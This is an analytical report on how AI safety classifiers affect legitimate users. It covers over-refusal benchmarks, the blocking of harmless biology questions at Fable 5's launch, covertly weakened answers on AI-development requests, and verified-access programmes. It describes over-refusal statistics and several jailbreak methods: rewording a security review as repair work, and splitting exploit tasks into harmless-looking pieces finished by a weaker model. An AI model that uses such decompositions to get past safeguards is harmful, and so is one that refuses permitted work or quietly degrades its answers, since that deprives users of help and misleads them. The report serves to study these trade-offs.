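Later models show the same gap between the average refusal rate and the rates for particular kinds of work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates on medical exam questions well above Anthropic's average of less than 5% of sessions. The most extreme case comes from *EnigmaForge* (2026), a set of puzzles that hide a question inside a story. A content filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got through,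 so it could clearly solve them. The much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did not have this problem. Few people work on puzzles like these, so the blocks would barely affect Anthropic's overall figures.

### What tests of over-refusal measure

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving models requests they should answer. The first test set made for this purpose, XSTest, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences and finds more over-refusal on XSTest than on ordinary questions. It also finds that the rate depends on the combination of defence and model, so a filter that works well with one model may not work as well with another.

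For biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the target protein. In one task, the first version asks for a binder, a protein that attaches to another protein, for a harmless human target. The second names a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third names a bacterial toxin that the US government regulates. Because the wording is otherwise so similar, a difference in refusals should reflect how dangerous the model or its filter rates the target.

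Among 19 models, Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless versions, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while most of the others refused less than 7%. Refusal rates also varied by task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those to design an enzyme. An average for biology, or even for protein design, would hide that difference.

Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Opus 4.6 (33.3%), while both models refused every request in the most dangerous tier. Weidener and colleagues call this a step backwards, and on their test it was. But their prompts are all plain requests, so the test couldn't have detected the benefit if Anthropic tightened its safeguards to stop disguised ones.

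Their ranking of models also depends on which requests a model ought to refuse. They subtract each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its refusal rate on the most dangerous tier, so 1 is perfect and 0 means no discrimination. Grok 4.20 scores 0.79 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.13. But a binder for a toxin could be the start of an antidote, so refusing to help with one isn't clearly right. When they replace that tier with 15 plainly harmful prompts, Grok scores 0.97 and Gemini 0.92. Gemini does badly on the first measure mainly because it helps with dual-use requests, which some people would count in its favour.

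Different tests can also give opposite impressions of the same model. *SciHazard* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8% of harmless science questions and only 54.5% of harmful ones. In RefusalBench, the same model refused 32.3% of the harmless prompts and all 15 of the plainly harmful ones. Over-refusal looks almost solved on a third test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), for which 15 specialists with doctorates wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to general users and 144 that it should answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 13 models, all of which responded as expected to at least 97% of the 144.

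Much of the disagreement probably comes from the content of the prompts. BioTIER's permitted questions cover benign biology and general or widely known facts about risky subjects, while RefusalBench's prompts are requests for working protocols. The tests also cover different models. A developer could quote whichever result suited it, so a claim that a model "rarely over-refuses in biology" means little without the test's name and some sample questions.

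*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 real cybersecurity prompts from a contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. They refused none of the requests about analysing logs, but 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about hardening a system (closing off ways to break in). They refused 30.5% of prompts with words like "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. The percentages don't describe current products, because the models date from 2024 and the study measured their own refusals, not blocks by a separate classifier. The study also included only legitimate prompts, so a model that never refused anything would have got a perfect score.

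None of these tests measures B, the harm done by a refusal. Most count every prompt equally, however often people ask something similar, and they mostly use single questions, so they don't measure the harm of a block halfway through a long job. Outsiders also usually can't tell whether the model or a classifier produced a refusal. Nearly all the refusals by Anthropic's models in RefusalBench cited safety policy, which is consistent with a classifier but doesn't prove that one produced them.

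Some refusals also come from the written rules, which a more accurate classifier would only enforce more faithfully. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) argues that broad topic bans can block too many legitimate defenders. It proposes judging a request by its technical content, including how much it would help an attack or a defence and how often legitimate users need it.

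### Why nobody can guarantee that a classifier will hold

Anthropic's classifiers have survived long periods of testing and then failed. In February 2025 Anthropic put a version that covered chemical weapons online for a week and invited the public to attack it. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version of the 2026 system, but experts outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

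Anthropic's published testing of the final version has found no universal jailbreak, but 198,000 failed attempts are weak evidence that the next attacker will fail. That record would be compatible with a success rate as high as one in 66,000 even if future attempts were drawn at random from the same pool. They won't be, because attackers learn from one another and drop whatever doesn't work. Government testers in the US and Britain have also attacked versions of these systems, which widens the range of methods tried but can't cover every possible method.

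Engineers can sometimes prove that software will never do a certain thing, but they need an exact definition of that thing. Nobody has an exact definition of "helps to make a weapon" that covers every language, phrasing and context. A classifier learns an approximation from a finite number of examples, and people can write endless requests that resemble none of them. The software around the classifier can fail too. During the 2025 tests, a programming error let participants read a little more of an answer after the classifier had flagged it.

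A classifier that blocked everything would be impossible to bypass but useless. The White House reportedly demanded safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass, but no known method can provide them for a model that still answers questions about biology or software.

An attack that gets past a classifier can still make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA fell from 74% to 49% under one kind of attack and to 32% under another. Anthropic worries about the gap between those two results because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

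Anthropic also offers a simple model of why partial protection might be enough. Suppose that making a weapon takes 50 steps, and that an attacker with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of getting each one right. With the classifiers in place, the attacker gets full instructions 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise, which lowers the chance to 77% per step. The chance of completing all 50 steps then falls by a factor of about 36,000. (Anthropic's own simulation gives a median of 100,000.)

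That result depends heavily on the attacker getting only one try at each step. Anthropic acknowledges that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking again. If they can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the factor drops from 36,000 to about 13. Much of the protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account or retrains the classifier.

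## What Fable 5's classifiers cost legitimate users

In January 2026 Anthropic had a weapons classifier that refused about one request in 2,000. In June it launched Fable 5 with filters that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic had decided it needed to block more biology, and it wanted to release the model before it had built a more precise filter.

### Launching early with a blunt filter

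Anthropic's older biology filters covered a narrow set of questions about weapons. At the launch, Anthropic said it no longer trusted so narrow a filter because it feared that well-resourced attackers would use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become good at real scientific problems. In one test, Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable 5, predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. They had no special training for this task but outperformed models built for work on proteins. The same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus.

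In cybersecurity, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before launch, but it still chose a much wider safety margin than before. It admitted that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". The filters resisted attacks well. When one outside partner tested Fable 5 with harmful requests, both with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, the model complied with none of the requests. Outsiders in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for jailbreaks and found no universal one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

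The developer could have held the whole model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Launching early instead left biology users little worse off, since they would have gone without Fable's help either way, and everyone else got the model sooner. The first big improvement to the biology filter came on 7 August, just over eight weeks after launch, so a student with biology questions waited about as long as the delay might have lasted. For almost three of those eight weeks, nobody could use Fable because of the government's order.

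Anthropic could also have accepted more risk and launched with a narrower filter, which would have given biology users two more months of help. Whether that would have been worth it depends on how much harm the narrower filter would have let through.

### "What is protein?"

The day after the launch, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to the weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the same question soon got a normal answer, but says the filters are almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

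An anonymous author checked this more systematically in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The author asked Fable 5 the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a general exam for language models, each in a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
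|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body recovers from hard exercise. The classifiers almost certainly caused these blocks, because the model itself rarely refuses harmless questions. When Anthropic later tested Fable 5 without its classifiers, the model refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects.

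The test is small, and the author warns that it measured the classifier at one moment and that Anthropic can retune the classifier at any time. Fifteen questions are enough to show that the filter blocked most high-school biology, but too few to support the author's conclusion that it treated school biology more harshly than virology. If the filter blocked both at the same rate, a gap of four questions or more would still appear about one time in ten. The test also used only multiple-choice questions, which few people ask outside an exam.

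It also gives almost no information about the cybersecurity filter. The author suggests that this filter may react more to code and practical operations than to concepts, which fits Anthropic's account of training it mainly on long tasks that a model carries out by itself. The 15 computer-security questions that got through don't help explain why a programmer's debugging session would keep falling back to Opus.

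Anthropic reported a far lower figure, with fallbacks in less than 5% of sessions. Both figures can be right. Half of the 120 questions came from biology, chemistry or medicine, and Fable 5 blocked 72% of those and none of the others. If one in 20 real sessions contained such a question, blocking 72% of them would affect about 3.6% of all sessions.

Anthropic's figure also counts correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions that the classifiers disrupted by mistake (The Hacker News, 2026). But the figure could fall even if the classifiers don't improve. For example, a nurse whose Fable questions keep going to Opus may take them elsewhere, which would lower the share of sessions with a fallback.

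### The limits that users could not see

When the biology or cybersecurity filter sent a request to Opus, the user saw a notice. At launch, Fable 5 still answered requests about building frontier AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling the user.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage from the 319-page system card. The passage's examples include software for a model's first and largest stage of training, systems for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, and Anthropic argued that enforcing this rule through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

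Goldman reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, which would be 3,000 requests a day on a service that receives 10 million. The policy was a problem for many more people, because anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning had to wonder whether Fable had failed or Anthropic had held it back. A researcher measuring how well Fable does AI research might have recorded the weakened answers as the model's best.

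The critics had different objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, objected to the secrecy. Understanding AI quotes him calling a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without its user's knowledge. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected to the restriction itself. He thought it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, complained that the limits would also hold back people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

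The day after launch, Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy. It apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that companies using Fable through their own software would also get a reason for each refusal. This addressed the complaint that users weren't told, but Howard and Ball had little reason to be satisfied, because Anthropic still withheld Fable's help on flagged requests. Willison welcomed the change but said it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

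In the same statement, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. One likely reason is that an attacker who sees which wording triggered a visible block can rephrase the request until it gets through, so the developer has to block more harmless requests that resemble it. A hidden limit can be narrower because attackers don't see what triggered it. But hidden limits also produce false positives, and the people affected can't report them. Some of the increase after a switch to visible blocks would therefore be mistakes that nobody had noticed.

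### Two corrections, and what stayed blocked

On 7 August Anthropic announced that a retrained biology classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Users could ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and health professionals could get more help with clinical work. By then the classifier was also sending blocked requests to the newer Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so users lost somewhat less when a request was blocked.

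Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and the design of molecules. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as curbing false positives while continuing to bar dual-use work. Anthropic said that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. So the 85% cut helped patients and students a great deal but did much less for researchers. Anthropic presumably intended many of the remaining fallbacks, so they are not false positives by its definition.

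The cybersecurity classifier changed on 1 September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to claudefa.st, an unofficial site about Claude, the new version led to about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session. Part of that drop probably came from Anthropic's decision to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. But the classifier also fired less often on plainly defensive work, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to a break-in.

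To test this, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out those that were purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5 did, though more than Opus 5. Opus users may not be typical of Fable users, and another language model would sometimes label different conversations as defensive. The result also depends on which version of Fable 5 is the baseline. Anthropic made Fable 5's filter stricter on 1 July by adding a classifier after the government's review, so a comparison with the July version would partly measure the removal of those extra blocks.

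Fallbacks would also fall if the classifier missed more misuse, so a fall doesn't show how much misuse gets through. For cybersecurity, there is some separate evidence. Anthropic ran an automated attacker that could call the model 400 times per task and return to an earlier point whenever a classifier blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5. The firm Gray Swan tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions, and succeeded with two of the dual-use ones.

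Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working exploit from Fable alone, but they produced four by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the dangerous steps. Fable contributed things like fixes, tests and explanations of a type of flaw. To prevent this, Anthropic would have to block some of the help that ordinary programmers ask for most.

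There is less public evidence for biology. Anthropic said it had verified that the August classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gave no figure for how many it missed. The new version could block 85% less and still miss nothing important, since the launch version blocked questions about giraffes, but an outsider can't confirm that from the fallback rate.

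Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards still in place, and says they made it possible to release the model to all users. It had also expanded the programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for Mythos. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the new model is faster and cheaper than Fable 5.1. Most users therefore get a better model for less money, but a virologist without access to Mythos is in much the same position as in August.

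### What a block costs

Fallback counts show how often a classifier fired, but not how much each user lost, which could range from a few seconds to the use of the model for an entire line of research.

People whose field is still blocked probably lose the most. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had helped the company's protein designers do parts of drug design about ten times faster, and that nine of the 14 protein targets in one study had yielded strong candidates. A drug company that has only Fable gets little of this benefit, because Anthropic blocks the design of molecules. The estimate comes from Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic sells the model, so it may be too high. But even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, the $1 per wrongful block in the earlier example would be far too low for a drug designer.

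More often, the user gets a weaker answer. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The loss is modest and many users would not notice it, but the measurement is useful because it isolates the filter's effect on people who never asked for anything dangerous.

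Blocks can also stop work altogether. In the 120-question test, Claude Code returned an error for each blocked question and did not switch to Opus. The author warns that when one agent has handed parts of a job to others, one such error can halt the whole session. For example, if a publisher has an agent write quizzes overnight for every chapter of a school science course, and the evolution chapter triggers the filter, the quizzes on electricity and magnetism may not get written either.

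Lost trust is harder to measure and extends to users whom the classifiers never block. When Fable 5 returned in July, many users insisted that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, an outside testing group took a day to find that the model was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Only three weeks earlier, Anthropic had admitted to secretly weakening some answers, so users had some reason to suspect it of doing so again. Customers who can't tell a filter from a worse model may check every answer twice or pay for a second provider, even if most answers came from Fable.

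Data retention is a drawback even for customers who never trigger a classifier. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi lists Anthropic's 30-day retention rule and the broad biology filter among the drawbacks of a model that otherwise seemed to him obviously the best. Anthropic said it would not train new models on the data, would log every time a person looked at it, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. A hospital or law firm that has promised never to let an outside company store its records might still be unable to use the model. Anthropic also uses the stored conversations to find false positives, so ending retention could slow improvements to the filters.

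Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention among customers' complaints, along with price and safeguards. According to claudefa.st, the new arrangement lets business customers keep the data on their own cloud systems starting in the autumn, and eligible customers could have zero retention until then. Anthropic therefore eased this burden within three months, at least for businesses.

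Some users have probably moved to other models, but it's hard to tell from outside how many did so because of the classifiers, since price and performance also changed several times over the summer. Some switched to another Anthropic model, as the company recommends Opus 5 to verified security professionals whose work Fable blocks. Judging by the protein-design test by Weidener and colleagues, a protein designer who switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would often have been refused again, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would usually have helped, as it would have helped an attacker. Both companies have since released newer models, and a test of specialist prompts doesn't show whether their ordinary users are blocked more or less often than Fable's.

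## Requests that serve both defence and attack, and access for verified users

When Fable refuses a virologist or a penetration tester, the classifier is often working as Anthropic intended. An attacker could send the same request, so Anthropic blocks it for everyone. More accurate classifiers can't solve this problem. A developer that wants to help defenders without helping attackers has to learn something about who is asking, and several developers now run programmes to do that.

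### What the text cannot show

A classifier gives identical text an identical score, so when a hospital's security team and an extortionist send the same request, the developer can help both or neither. Escape, a company that uses AI for security testing, points out that anyone who asks a model to find a flaw and prove that it is exploitable has "just described an attack", and that a defender runs the same attack to fix the flaw first.

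A scan of a large program can produce hundreds of suspected flaws, many of them harmless. Defenders want working demonstrations to show which ones to repair first. Running a demonstration again afterwards shows whether the repair worked.

Biology has the same problem, at stages that vary between projects. A laboratory making a live vaccine may ask the same questions as someone who plans to release the pathogen, until the pathogen has been grown. The research that led to captopril, a blood pressure drug, started with dangerous knowledge about how snake venom works, so a filter that blocked questions on that subject would have blocked the research at the start.

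The rest of a conversation can help show whether a request is for defence or attack. Someone who uploads a whole software project, with its tests and its list of known bugs, is more likely to be its maintainer than someone who pastes in a single file. But Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and it cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of those programmes could describe a real laboratory and its equipment, and lie only about the purpose.

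### The security executives' letter

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic had no practical way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter of protest to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The number of signatories grew quickly, from just over 30 in Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) to more than 100 in SC Media and nearly 150 by 16 June in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Signatories included security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026).

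The signatories argued that the Amazon technique only got Fable to do secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and the openly available Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do similar work. They asked the government to lift the order. In future, they wanted it to consult industry and academia, make rules through a democratic process, enforce them openly, give developers time to fix problems, and restrict no more than public safety requires.

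Katie Moussouris, who created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, signed the letter and seems to have been the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems, but it helped when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris calls this the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day, and argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at fixing bugs.

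Moussouris had seen a similar problem in export law. In 2013 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered incident response and the reporting of flaws to software makers. Moussouris served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating the text and won exemptions for defensive activity. The negotiators had to specify what people were doing with the software, because a description of the software alone covered both attack and defence.

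Moussouris gives good reasons to think that Amazon's demonstration was not dangerous by itself, and Anthropic's tests support her, since much weaker models reproduced it. She was also partly right about the drawbacks of a fix, because the classifier that Anthropic added in July interrupted routine coding more often.

But the letter also asked the government to lift the restrictions on Mythos 5, and the claim "not uniquely good" is less convincing for that model. Fortune (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Stamos himself distinguishes between the two models in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). He says that only Mythos models could turn proofs of single flaws into fully autonomous attacks, and that nobody could give Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core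 of a widely used operating system, and ask for every security bug.

But Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so the limits Stamos described must come largely from Fable's classifiers. The Amazon researchers had just bypassed one of them, so an official could reasonably ask what else might get through, even if this demonstration was harmless.

The argument about substitutes also weakens the signatories' complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". If GPT-5.5 reviews code equally well, defenders could have switched to it for a few weeks and lost little. The complaint matters only if Fable was better at something defenders needed. It may well have been better at long repair jobs, but then an attacker who got past the classifiers might have gained something from Fable too.

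### Do these tools help defenders more than attackers?

The letter reflects a more general claim that security tools of this kind help defenders more than attackers. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* calls them "on net, defense-dominant", because defenders vastly outnumber attackers and patch at scale. TJ Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, told Defense One's sister publication that what matters is "who finds the weakness first, the defender or the attacker". But defenders who find it first also have to install a patch before attackers find the same flaw.

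A rough model shows how much depends on this. Suppose a program has a flaw that nobody knows about. Defenders and attackers are both looking for it, and each side working alone would need 300 days on average. Once defenders find it, they need another 30 days to patch every copy. If each side has a constant chance of finding the flaw on any given day, the probability that defenders find it first and finish patching in time is

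d / (d + a) × e^(−aT)

where d and a are the daily rates at which defenders and attackers find the flaw, and T is the number of days patching takes. The fraction is the chance that defenders find it first, and the other term is the chance that attackers don't find it during the patching. In the table, the new model makes either side's search ten times faster.

| Situation | Chance that defenders patch in time |
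|---|---|
| Neither side has the new model | 45% |
| Both sides have it | 18% |
| Both sides have it, and patching is also ten times faster | 45% |
| Only defenders have it | 82% |
| Defenders have it, and attackers search five times faster with other models | 40% |
| Defenders are blocked, and attackers search five times faster with other models | 10% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Giving both sides the same tool leaves each equally likely to find the flaw first. It also makes attackers more likely to find the flaw during the 30 days of patching, so defenders are worse off unless they patch faster too.

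Patching seems to be the bottleneck. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives Mythos to organisations that maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Someone then has to repair each flaw, and every affected organisation has to install the repair. Members of Congress warned in a May letter (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026) that AI was finding flaws at a scale existing public and private processes were not equipped to handle. A patch also reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new, so a hospital that updates slowly may be in more danger after the patch is released than before.

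On the other hand, a flaw stays fixed once everyone has patched it. If models can fix decades of old flaws faster than programmers add new ones, defenders should gain in the long run even if the first year is bad. After Fable's return, Moussouris complained that its guardrails left bugs in place and only made them harder to find.

In the table, defenders do best when they get the model first, though the head start helps only organisations that patch during it. Glasswing's first partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before Fable became public, but about 150 more organisations joined only a week before the launch. In August, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* described a "defenders' window" and predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months.

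Whom to block depends mostly on whether attackers have substitutes for the model. In the last two rows they do, and blocking defenders cuts the chance of patching in time from 40% to 10%. The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, similarly argues that sophisticated attackers had combined several models into capable systems before Fable existed, and that controls mainly slow down defenders who can't build such systems. But if attackers have no substitute, blocking everyone is better, because releasing the model to both sides lowers the chance of patching in time from 45% to 18%.

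Both situations probably exist. A state intelligence service can build its own tools, while a small-time extortionist might depend on whatever a public model will do. Substitutes plainly existed for the code review in Amazon's paper, but the evidence of substitutes for fully autonomous attacks in June was much weaker.

The case for defence is weaker still in biology. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than patching software, and people can't all be vaccinated in advance against pathogens that nobody has made yet.

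### Using information about the person

Verified access is meant to give the model only to defenders. The developer checks who users are and what work they do, then loosens the classifiers for those who pass.

Suppose a developer receives a million requests for working exploits, 1,000 of them from attackers, and blocks any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Without any information about the senders, it has to block all million. Suppose instead that verified users send 90% of the legitimate requests, and that attackers who slipped through the checks send 1% of the harmful ones. Only about 1 in 90,000 of the verified requests is harmful, so the developer can answer them. Among the remaining requests, however, the harmful share rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, so people who didn't or couldn't get verified look ten times as suspicious as before, even if they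 behave the same way.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, and offers qualified professionals looser limits at three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws | No default limit | Two days |
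| Red Team Access | Organisations that do offensive testing | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test critical systems such as power grids | The highest-risk testing and research | 25 | None |

Individual applicants need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw, while a company's own team has to show, among other things, that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. This approval distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in, and a classifier can't detect it from the text of a request.

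Even verified users may not use Claude to cause physical damage or interfere in elections. Anthropic also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, though this presumably catches only attackers careless enough to state one. Verification for cybersecurity doesn't relax the biology filter. Anthropic warns that its classifiers will still wrongly block some permitted work.

A defender may first learn of the access programme from a refusal. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help analyse a worm that targets Claude Code, and received a refusal with a link to an earlier version of the programme.

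Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology requests. Credentials are probably less informative in biology than in cybersecurity. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. A state weapons programme can supply its staff with genuine degrees, a real laboratory and an institutional letter of approval, so the developer still has to monitor how verified biologists use its models.

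OpenAI's equivalent for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, restricts the GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders. Escape joined it and Anthropic's programme in the same month, so a firm can belong to both and need not depend on one company's judgement.

Google chose a blunter method for its most powerful model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September the company gave only restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, withholding it from the public for the time being. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos Preview in April. Withholding a model protects against misuse by the general public even without a good classifier. But it also keeps the model from translators, accountants and everyone else whose work has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Releasing Fable and Mythos as a pair avoids most of that loss,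 provided that Fable's classifiers block misuse.

### People the checks leave out

Anthropic's rules favour established organisations. Individuals can get Defense Access, but an independent researcher who writes exploits can't apply for Red Team Access alone. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with recognised certificates, and show evidence of recent work. A new firm might need the model to win its first clients, but it can't get access until it has already worked for clients. Students have a similar problem, because people generally learn offensive security by practising it, and Anthropic reserves help with this for organisations that already do it professionally.

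Small laboratories may also struggle to pay. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for a year, which should help, but a virologist would still need verification for work that the biology filter blocks.

Anthropic's approval covers a firm's own systems by default, and a firm that works for clients needs separate approval for each service it sells. If its staff operate Claude for a client, the client may see only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These rules stop a verified firm from reselling its access to an attacker, but they also give Anthropic a say in which security products other companies can build on its best models.

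Anthropic's programme is open to foreign defenders and accepts several foreign credentials. But accounts that try to use Claude from unsupported locations risk a ban, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. In late June, the US government allowed Mythos 5 to return, first for more than 100 trusted American organisations, as The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported. American military bases in Japan depend on local power, water and communications, according to a commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). Excluding Japanese utilities from access would therefore weaken American defences as well as Japan's.

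### Stolen accounts, privacy and control of the list

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. The risk is real, since the worm AppSec Santa was studying searched developers' computers for login tokens. Anthropic requires participants to replace access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will ban long-lived keys and require phishing-resistant logins even for Defense Access. Organisations with Red Team Access must also run background checks and use devices they control. These precautions are sensible but may be expensive for a two-person firm. Exempting small firms, however, would make their accounts the easiest to steal.

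Verified access makes privacy harder to protect because the developer has to know who users are and monitor what they do. Blockport reports that the company Persona handles Anthropic's identity checks, and that Anthropic promises not to train models on the identity data. Anthropic also keeps participants' conversations by default, and people may review those that its automated systems flag. A penetration tester's conversations could contain a list of a client's unpatched flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

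Whoever keeps the list of verified users also gains power over them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but Anthropic's published rules describe no appeal to anyone outside the company. A testing firm could lose its clients if Anthropic withdrew its access by mistake, and it would have to persuade Anthropic itself to reverse the decision. An outside appeals body would help, but its members would need access to users' conversations, which would further reduce privacy.

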